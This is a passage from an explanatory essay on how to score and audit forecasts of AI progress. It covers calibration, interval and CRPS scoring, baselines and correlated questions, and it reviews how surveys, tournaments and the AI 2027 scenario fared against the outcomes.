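The forecaster who says 95% and 5% has the opposite problem. Discrimination is still 0.09, but miscalibration is 0.0225 because the stated probabilities are 15 points too extreme. The score is about 0.18, which still looks good. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that such a forecaster can mislead anyone who has to weigh a probability against potential losses. A company that is willing to release an AI system when the chance of a serious accident is below 10% will go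 ahead on a forecast of 5%, even though events that this forecaster rates at 5% happen 20% of the time.

Calibration is hard to measure from only a few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, exactly four of them will happen only 41% of the time. The other 59% of the time, the forecasts will look miscalibrated by chance. Forecasters also use many different probabilities, so auditors have to group similar ones, and the result can depend on the cutoffs they choose. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method that sets the groups from the data, which at least prevents auditors from choosing groups that give the result they want.

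### Ranges and other numerical forecasts

When a forecast is a range with a stated probability, the simplest check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. About nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% ranges should contain it.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers about 30 questions concerning 2027 and 2030. Half asked for probabilities and half for ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini found overconfidence in the responses before 2027. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result.

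Carlini's readers could have given a range of 0 to 100% and been certain to be right. He found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. Poor coverage on a single question would not prove much, since one surprising result can make many careful people wrong at once. The respondents were volunteers from his readership, so the finding may not apply to professional forecasters.

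Respondents to a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, did much better. They could add 80% ranges to their forecasts of quantities. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a little over three-quarters of these ranges contained the true value, varying from 57.7% for AI companies' revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. The overall share is close to the intended 80%, but it is based on about 900 ranges for only seven outcomes, so one different result could have changed it noticeably.

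Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster can mix absurdly wide ranges with absurdly narrow ones so that 90% of them contain the outcome. A better rule also penalizes width. One proper rule for 90% ranges sets the penalty at the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If a benchmark score turns out to be 75, a range of 60–70 gets a penalty of 10 + 20 × 5 = 110, while a range of 40–90 gets only 50. If the score is 65, the narrow range gets 10 and the wide one still gets 50.

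When forecasters give a full probability distribution, auditors can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A distribution implies a probability that the result will be at or below any threshold, such as 50, 51 or 52. The CRPS applies the Brier score to each of these yes-or-no forecasts and adds up the scores over all thresholds. It is the integral over x of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², where F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

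If the forecaster names a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes. A forecast of 70 scores 5 if the result is 75 and 20 if it is 90. A forecaster who instead spreads the probability evenly between 60 and 80 gets lower, and so better, scores of 2.9 and 16.7, because that forecast allows for some uncertainty.

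The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it depends only on the probability density at the actual result, not on how likely the forecaster thought nearby values were. The forecaster who chose 60 to 80 would get the same infinite penalty for a result of 81 as for a result of 20. The CRPS penalizes near misses less, which makes it more suitable for most benchmark forecasts.

The choice of scoring rule affected how two forecasts published by Metaculus compared. One is the median of its users' forecasts. The other combines them by giving more weight to users with good records and pushing the result towards the extremes. On 88 numerical questions about AI, the two had similar CRPS values, 0.096 for the median and 0.103 for the other, but the median had a larger advantage on the logarithmic score. A Metaculus researcher explained that users had been overconfident on the questions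 they got most wrong, and that pushing their forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse.

### Baselines

A score means little until the auditor compares it with a baseline, a simple rival forecast that took no special knowledge to make. Skill is the improvement over it:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% for the ten events has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 against a baseline of always saying 50%.

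Always saying 50% is a weak baseline when events are rare. If one event in ten happens, always saying 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill of 0.52 relative to always saying 50%, but −0.33 relative to always saying 10%. AI forecasting questions are often about whether something dramatic will happen by an early date, so a forecaster can look impressive by saying "probably not" to everything.

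Nobody knows the overall share of events that will happen until they have all resolved, so a fair baseline uses only what people knew when they made the forecasts, such as the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in earlier years. For benchmark scores and time horizons, the obvious baseline is the recent trend extended to the closing date. Experts whose forecasts are no more accurate than that trend may still understand AI well, but their understanding isn't improving their forecasts.

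The baseline can also determine how impressive a result looks. Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its users' median on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, a skill of 0.17 against a baseline of always saying 50%. For numerical questions, its baseline spread the probability evenly over the range each question allowed and scored 0.172, so the median's score of 0.096 is a skill of 0.44. These results don't support Metaculus's conclusion that its users did better on numerical questions, because the second baseline assigns absurd values the same probability as sensible ones and gets worse if the question writer sets a wide range.

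### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey also provides a few real probabilities to score. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked respondents whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to act without human control) and 30% for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A fourth question, about persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category.

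Epoch AI reports that all three levels rose. The penalties are 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.1225 for autonomy and 0.49 for CBRN, so the mean Brier score is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% for each. The logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at 0.72 against 0.69.

The outcome is almost no evidence that the respondents knew nothing. If 60%, 65% and 30% were exactly the right probabilities and the three events were independent, a forecaster who gave those probabilities would still score worse than a coin flip about 40% of the time. The probability of all three events happening would be 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3, or 11.7%, compared with 12.5% if each were a coin flip. The outcome therefore favours the coin over the respondents by a factor of only 1.07.

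The verdict also depends on how the disputed CBRN question is resolved. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that two OpenAI models had already settled the cybersecurity and autonomy questions. They expected to mark the CBRN question "ambiguous" because OpenAI had replaced its framework in April and now tracked those dangers differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. In July 2026, a copy of the question on Metaculus was still unresolved and showed a 10% chance.

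If the auditor drops the CBRN question, the mean falls to 0.141. If the auditor resolves it as "no", the mean is 0.124, about half the coin flip's score. The three forecasts can therefore look useless or excellent depending on how the auditor interprets a discontinued company document.

The number of questions needed to distinguish a forecaster from a coin flip depends on how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% has an average lead over a coin flip of 0.09 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.24. After ten questions the standard error, the typical error in the measured average lead, is 0.076, nearly as large as the lead itself. The expected lead is twice its standard error after about 28 independent questions. For a forecaster who can only separate 60% events from 40% events, this takes nearly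 400 questions.

### Forecasts that fail together

These numbers are calculated as if each question were a separate test, which is rarely true of questions about AI. The three risk levels concerned one company in one year, and a general improvement in its models could raise all of them. OpenAI also decided for itself when a model had crossed a threshold, so all three levels might have risen if it had become more cautious, without any change in what the models could do.

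The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give as much information as the actual ones. If the scores on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions have an effective sample size of n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size of the three risk questions is 1.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 64 questions to about 9, and the effective sample size stays below 10 however many questions are added.

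Metaculus defended its score of 0.207 against critics who had called its AI forecasts "near chance". It simulated the 64 questions many times, treating its users' average probabilities as correct, and got a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good reply to the critics, because it shows that forecasters with real knowledge could easily get such a score. But the simulation assumed that the questions resolved independently. If the outcomes had shared causes, the score would vary even more by chance, making it harder to prove either ignorance or skill.

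*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that this may overstate its confidence in the differences between systems. It gives the variety of its questions as a reason for less concern, but that reason is weaker for an audit confined to AI, where the questions are less varied.

Forecasters can also gain by gambling when many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of questions that depend on who wins an American election. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on an evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes one winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly has an equal chance of scoring 0.01 or 0.81. The gambler does worse on average, at 0.41, but has a 50% chance of finishing far ahead.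 Someone who assumes very fast or very slow AI progress can win a one-year contest in the same way.

The best remedy is to score forecasters over several separate periods. Within a period, the auditor can group questions that share a cause and give each group equal weight. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests this because duplicating an event otherwise increases its share of the total score. Five questions about coding benchmarks could then together count as much as one question about legislation.

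### Comparing forecasters on different questions

The researchers in the 2016 survey scored 0.21 on AI milestones, and Metaculus users scored 0.207 on their AI questions. These scores can't show which group was better, because the researchers were forecasting more than six years ahead, while Metaculus averages each forecast over the time a question is open, so its users could keep updating as news arrived.

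Question difficulty can affect scores far more than forecasting ability does. In a test of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to measure the model's share well, and people may differ more than these models did. Still, a forecaster can get a better score just by answering easier questions.

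Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone with an average score of p(1 − p) should protect it by skipping every question whose probability is between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. If the average is 0.16, p is 0.2, so the forecaster would answer only when an event is less than 20% or more than 80% likely. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on each question answered, but the average doesn't reward people for attempting hard questions.

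The usual solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions. The relative Brier score subtracts the score of the group's combined forecast from the individual's, so a negative score means the individual did better. For example, someone who gave 40% to a rise in OpenAI's CBRN level would get 0.36, against 0.49 for the median forecast, for a relative score of −0.13. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides by the standard deviation of scores on each question, so that a few questions with widely scattered answers don't dominate the result.

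Comparing two forecasters question by question also makes small differences easier to detect. As *ForecastBench* explains, if one system beats another by the same small margin on every question, the comparison will reveal it even when both systems' scores vary widely between questions. The forecasts should also be made at the same time. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model while AI Digest's survey was open, so people who answered late had information that earlier respondents lacked.

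When forecasters have answered only some of the same questions, the auditor can estimate each question's difficulty from everyone's results and subtract it from their scores, as ForecastBench's leaderboard does. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the leaderboard began converting the adjusted score to an index in March 2026, 100 × (1 − √score), on which higher is better. A score of 0.25 becomes 50, and 0.16 becomes 60.

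Both kinds of comparison hide mistakes that everyone makes. If all forecasters expect too little progress, questions about the events that surprise them will look hard, and the adjusted scores won't penalize the group for its shared error. To judge whether AI forecasters as a group can be trusted, an auditor also needs their unadjusted scores and a baseline that doesn't come from the forecasters.

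## Which way AI forecasts have been wrong

Forecasters show bias when they keep missing in the same direction, but scores don't reveal it. The CRPS, for example, gives a single-number forecast the same penalty whether it is ten points too high or ten points too low. An auditor looking for bias therefore uses signed errors, the result minus the forecast, so a positive error means AI did better than expected.

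Suppose AI beats the forecast by 10 points on three benchmarks and falls 10 points short on a fourth. The average size of the error is 10 points, but the average signed error is +5. The auditor has to reverse the sign on measures where lower is better, such as an error rate. Otherwise, faster-than-expected progress on one measure would cancel out faster-than-expected progress on another.

### Testing for a lean

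Signed errors are hard to average when some questions are about percentages and others about dollars. They also don't reflect how uncertain the forecaster was. If the forecaster gave a full probability distribution, the auditor can instead calculate how much of the probability lay below the true value. For example, if a forecaster gave a 70% chance of a score below 60 and the score is 60, the result is at the 70th percentile of the forecast.

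For a calibrated forecaster, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. The forecaster underestimated progress if too many results fall in the upper half, and overestimated it if too many fall in the lower half. A surplus at both ends means the forecaster was overconfident, which is a different fault from bias.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether results are spread evenly. It measures the largest gap, at any percentile, between the share of results below that percentile and the expected share. With 69 independent questions, the gap must exceed about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With four questions, it must exceed 62 points, so the test can easily miss a strong bias in a small set.

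The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the percentile method to his own forecasts. In July 2022 he predicted the best AI scores a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. His median forecast was therefore slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, though he warns that two questions are very few.

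Steinhardt's percentiles look good partly because he had just seen other people's forecasts turn out far too low. A year earlier, forecasters on the platform Hypermind had predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt says that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

### Leans that cancel out

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress, which Metaculus ran. It had 111 questions, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using Metaculus's combined forecast at the time each question closed.

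Forecasts can show no overall bias and still be biased on particular subjects. Prieto found no evidence of bias when applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the pooled questions, but Metaculus forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of papers published. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that difference could have been due to chance.

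Prieto doubts that all these measures are relevant to AI. Some of the questions about computing power concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and in some cases lack the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The auditor should decide which measures are relevant before the questions resolve, because deciding afterwards would let the auditor choose the result. Dropping these questions, for example, would remove most of the overestimates and make it look as if forecasters had simply underestimated AI.

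The forecasts were also overconfident. When a result fell below Metaculus's median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Only about 70% of the forecasts did better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range.

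Most of these questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they show that forecasters did not always underestimate AI. Prieto found no bias in forecasts on 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series, and he cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

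Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. One of these involves QuALITY, a benchmark of reading comprehension on long texts.

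| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. If the percentages are the forecast chances of AI doing at least this well, the MATH and MMLU scores were at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and above the 90th percentile of the superforecasters'. The QuALITY score was at about the 56th percentile of the experts' forecast, which is hardly an error.

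The strength of this evidence depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, calibrated forecasters would get an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. If the results always moved together, they would count as a single result, and those chances would rise to about one in ten and one in four. The truth is somewhere in between, so the evidence of miscalibration is fairly strong for the superforecasters and weak for the experts.

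On the climate questions, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

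In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results are therefore poor evidence that experts are better forecasters in general, because optimists about a technology will look accurate whenever it advances quickly. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

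A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

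A no-change rule would have missed most of the rise in AI benchmark scores. The rule did well overall because the tournament covered many subjects, so an audit that gives only the overall result would hide its failure on AI.

### The survey about 2025

Besides the questions about OpenAI's risk levels discussed above, AI Digest's survey asked respondents to forecast seven numbers for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents followed AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so this group seemed especially likely to expect too much from AI. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

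| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
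| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven results were above the median forecast, two of them only just. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below it, five or more would be above it 23% of the time, so the count doesn't show that the forecasts were systematically too low.

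Some of these close results are less impressive than they look. The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect because two errors largely cancelled. The median was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The RE-Bench result came from running one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher, which would make the forecast an underestimate.

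Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it believed the result was 66.3%. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points. The benchmark's maintainers also replaced or revised most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting a somewhat different test from the one that produced the result.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench more clearly than on any other benchmark. Based on their written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. These respondents misjudged how companies would behave, but may have been right about what the systems could do.

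The respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, because it thought only 5–10% of the problems were flawed. But a later OpenAI audit, described above, found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark. A system that hadn't seen the answers would then struggle to score above 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. The high forecasts are therefore weak evidence that respondents overestimated AI's programming ability.

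The largest error was about revenue. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The low starting figure therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest is because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

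Respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number, such as 1% or 2%. If so, the error is weak evidence of how they saw public opinion. But some of the few who answered more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public in 2025, and they were wrong about that year.

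### An expert panel with most results still to come

The LEAP panel is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so it should eventually provide a better test. The result that has attracted the most attention so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel forecast the best score that AI would reach. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast around the start of 2026. The 2026 question therefore can't resolve below 33%.

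A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. On this count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would still solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also takes the best score of any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely.

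The forecast was still too low, but auditors should be careful about counting errors before a question closes. Once a new record exceeds a forecast, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the closing date. Halfway through any set of questions about new records, nearly all the known errors will therefore be underestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias.

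Another LEAP question has the same problem. The institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. This time, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. Their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports.

All three medians now look too late. According to Telling the Future, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

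*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out chance. They had been ahead by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

The superforecasters on the panel had also argued that an early AI victory on ForecastBench might not mean much. The human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, many about weather, sport and financial data. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment repeats these objections. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are sound. Someone who predicted 2028 for this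 milestone didn't necessarily expect AI to forecast better than people by then.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

Audits of benchmark forecasts found that Hypermind's forecasters, both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Metaculus users and the LEAP experts all underestimated AI scores. One careless group or one badly designed survey is therefore unlikely to explain the error.

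The forecasters were partly surprised by the same events, however. Hypermind's forecasters and the tournament's participants both forecast scores on the MATH benchmark, where one model, Minerva, raised the best score from 7% to 50% in mid-2022. The superforecasters' first forecast for 2024 gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, because they hadn't taken Minerva into account. An auditor who counts every underestimate of MATH scores separately will count the same few years of progress in language models several times.

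Researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current systems fail, and companies then compete to improve on the popular ones. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores can therefore rise faster than general ability. A forecaster who underestimates them has still made an error, since the question was about the score, but may have a sound view of what AI can do at work.

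Not all the errors go one way. Respondents to the survey about 2025 showed no clear bias on benchmarks, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected about as many milestones as AI actually reached. The AI Futures Project overestimated the speed of progress in *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

There are too few questions about AI's social effects to tell whether forecasters generally overestimate or underestimate them. People often reconcile these results by saying that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects on society. Prieto's results and the forecast of public concern support that explanation. But revenue is also a social effect, and people who were unusually optimistic about AI underestimated revenue by almost half. OpenAI's risk levels, which depend partly on the company's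 own judgement, don't fit the explanation neatly either.

The evidence suggests that between 2021 and 2025, most groups of forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and superforecasters usually expected the least. Raising every new forecast to correct for this would be risky. Respondents who followed AI closely were already about right on several benchmarks for 2025, and raising their forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have made it less accurate.

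### What short-term accuracy shows about distant forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to test whether forecasters' accuracy so far shows whose forecasts about 2100 to trust, since those can't be graded yet. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

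Neither side in the dispute about long-term risk can therefore claim to have the better forecasters. Giving more weight to accurate participants would probably change the group's risk estimates little. Some estimates may still be better than others, because the institute compared accuracy with people's opinions about the distant future, not with whether those opinions will turn out to be right.

The test could also have missed a real relationship. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens any correlation between accuracy and views on risk. If lasting skill explains 30% of the variation in participants' scores, and the true correlation between skill and views on risk is 0.25, the expected correlation between scores and those views is 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

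A more basic problem is that many of the questions rewarded forecasters for expecting little change, which is usually a good rule over two or three years. Estimates of existential risk are about whether something unprecedented will happen over several decades. A forecaster who always expects the status quo could do very well on the short-term questions without having thought about existential risk.

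The four AI results are more relevant to the dispute about AI, and the experts did better on them. They gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If they all had one cause, the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1. Experts also gave much higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but these results can't settle that disagreement, because someone can correctly predict fast progress and still be wrong about whether it will lead to catastrophe.

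In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But the two groups' average accuracy scores on the benchmark questions were about the same, −0.014 and +0.059 respectively (higher is better), and the difference could easily be chance. According to Epoch AI, two people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive. One may think that high benchmark scores mean AI is close to doing most human work, while the other thinks that the benchmarks leave out most of what makes the work difficult. Their accuracy on benchmark questions therefore can't be used to tell which of them is right.

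*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It suggests using the results to decide how much weight to give each group's long-term forecasts. The records would help people choose whom to ask about next year's benchmarks. But using them to weight forecasts for 2050 assumes that those who forecast well over the short term also do so over the long term, and the evidence so far does not support that assumption.

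Questions that divide the two sides would be more useful, especially if they concern the steps between better benchmarks and large effects on society. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought "no" very likely. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over five to eight.

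## How a detailed scenario is graded

A scenario such as *AI 2027* combines dozens of forecasts into one story, and at least one of them will almost certainly turn out to be wrong. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Every added detail lowers that chance, but people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

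An auditor has to know how many claims should fail. If a scenario gives each of its 20 claims an 80% chance and those figures are right, about 16 should come true, so four wrong claims are no mark against it. If the claims are also independent, all 20 will come true about 1% of the time, and 12 or fewer about 3% of the time. But if they all depend on how fast AI improves, they will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes both of these results more likely.

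A scenario that gives every step its most likely length also tends to end too early, as readers pointed out in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's assessment of *AI 2027*. This is because a step can't take less than no time, but it can take far longer than expected. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. If the writer gives every step its most likely length, the story ends after 15 months. The average is 28.5 months, and the chance of finishing in 15 is only about 3%. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had also tried to make the whole trajectory plausible, rather than just picking the most likely event each time. The criticism therefore applies to *AI 2027* only in part.

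### Claims, speed and causes

A detailed scenario can't be graded as true or false as a whole, but auditors can grade its claims one by one. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It marks some claims as wrong and others as open or pending. For example, the claim that AI models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is open, because it had 18 months left. The scorecard does not count AI revenue as a success, because Aschenbrenner had sketched a figure of about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

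Grading claims as right or wrong is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the actual figure was 60% of the forecast or 5%. The most important claims also tend to have the latest dates, so they stay ungraded for years.

A second approach is to measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. This gives partial credit to predictions that come true late.

The third is to check whether events are causing each other in the way the scenario describes. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten, in *AI 2027* coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which leads to superintelligence by early 2028. If benchmark scores rose on schedule only because companies bought more chips, the scenario would get a good grade for speed even though its explanation was wrong.

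### The pace multiplier

The main example of grading by speed is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. Its method has four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of the future.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory and, if they are, estimate how fast they are moving relative to it.
4. Make the forecast for the remaining events correspondingly faster or slower.

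The third step produces a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

One item was the valuation of AI companies. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that figure only by October. The predicted rise took two months if "June" means the start of the month and three if it means the end, while the actual rise took about six. Valuations therefore rose at between 33% and 50% of the predicted pace. Lifland gives the project's own figure as 44% in the comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts. The range is wide because the prediction was for only a few months ahead, so a few weeks' difference changes the result considerably.

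Across all the numerical predictions, the project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The fourth step uses that figure to adjust the dates of later events. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. By the same calculation, the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for that, they got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

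This step assumes that the whole scenario is late by the same proportion. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* objected that errors in early predictions don't imply a constant delay in later ones. This objection is serious because *AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a small early delay or lead could grow.

The AI Futures Project gives the multiplier limited weight. Two months after the February grading, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

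### What the February grading found

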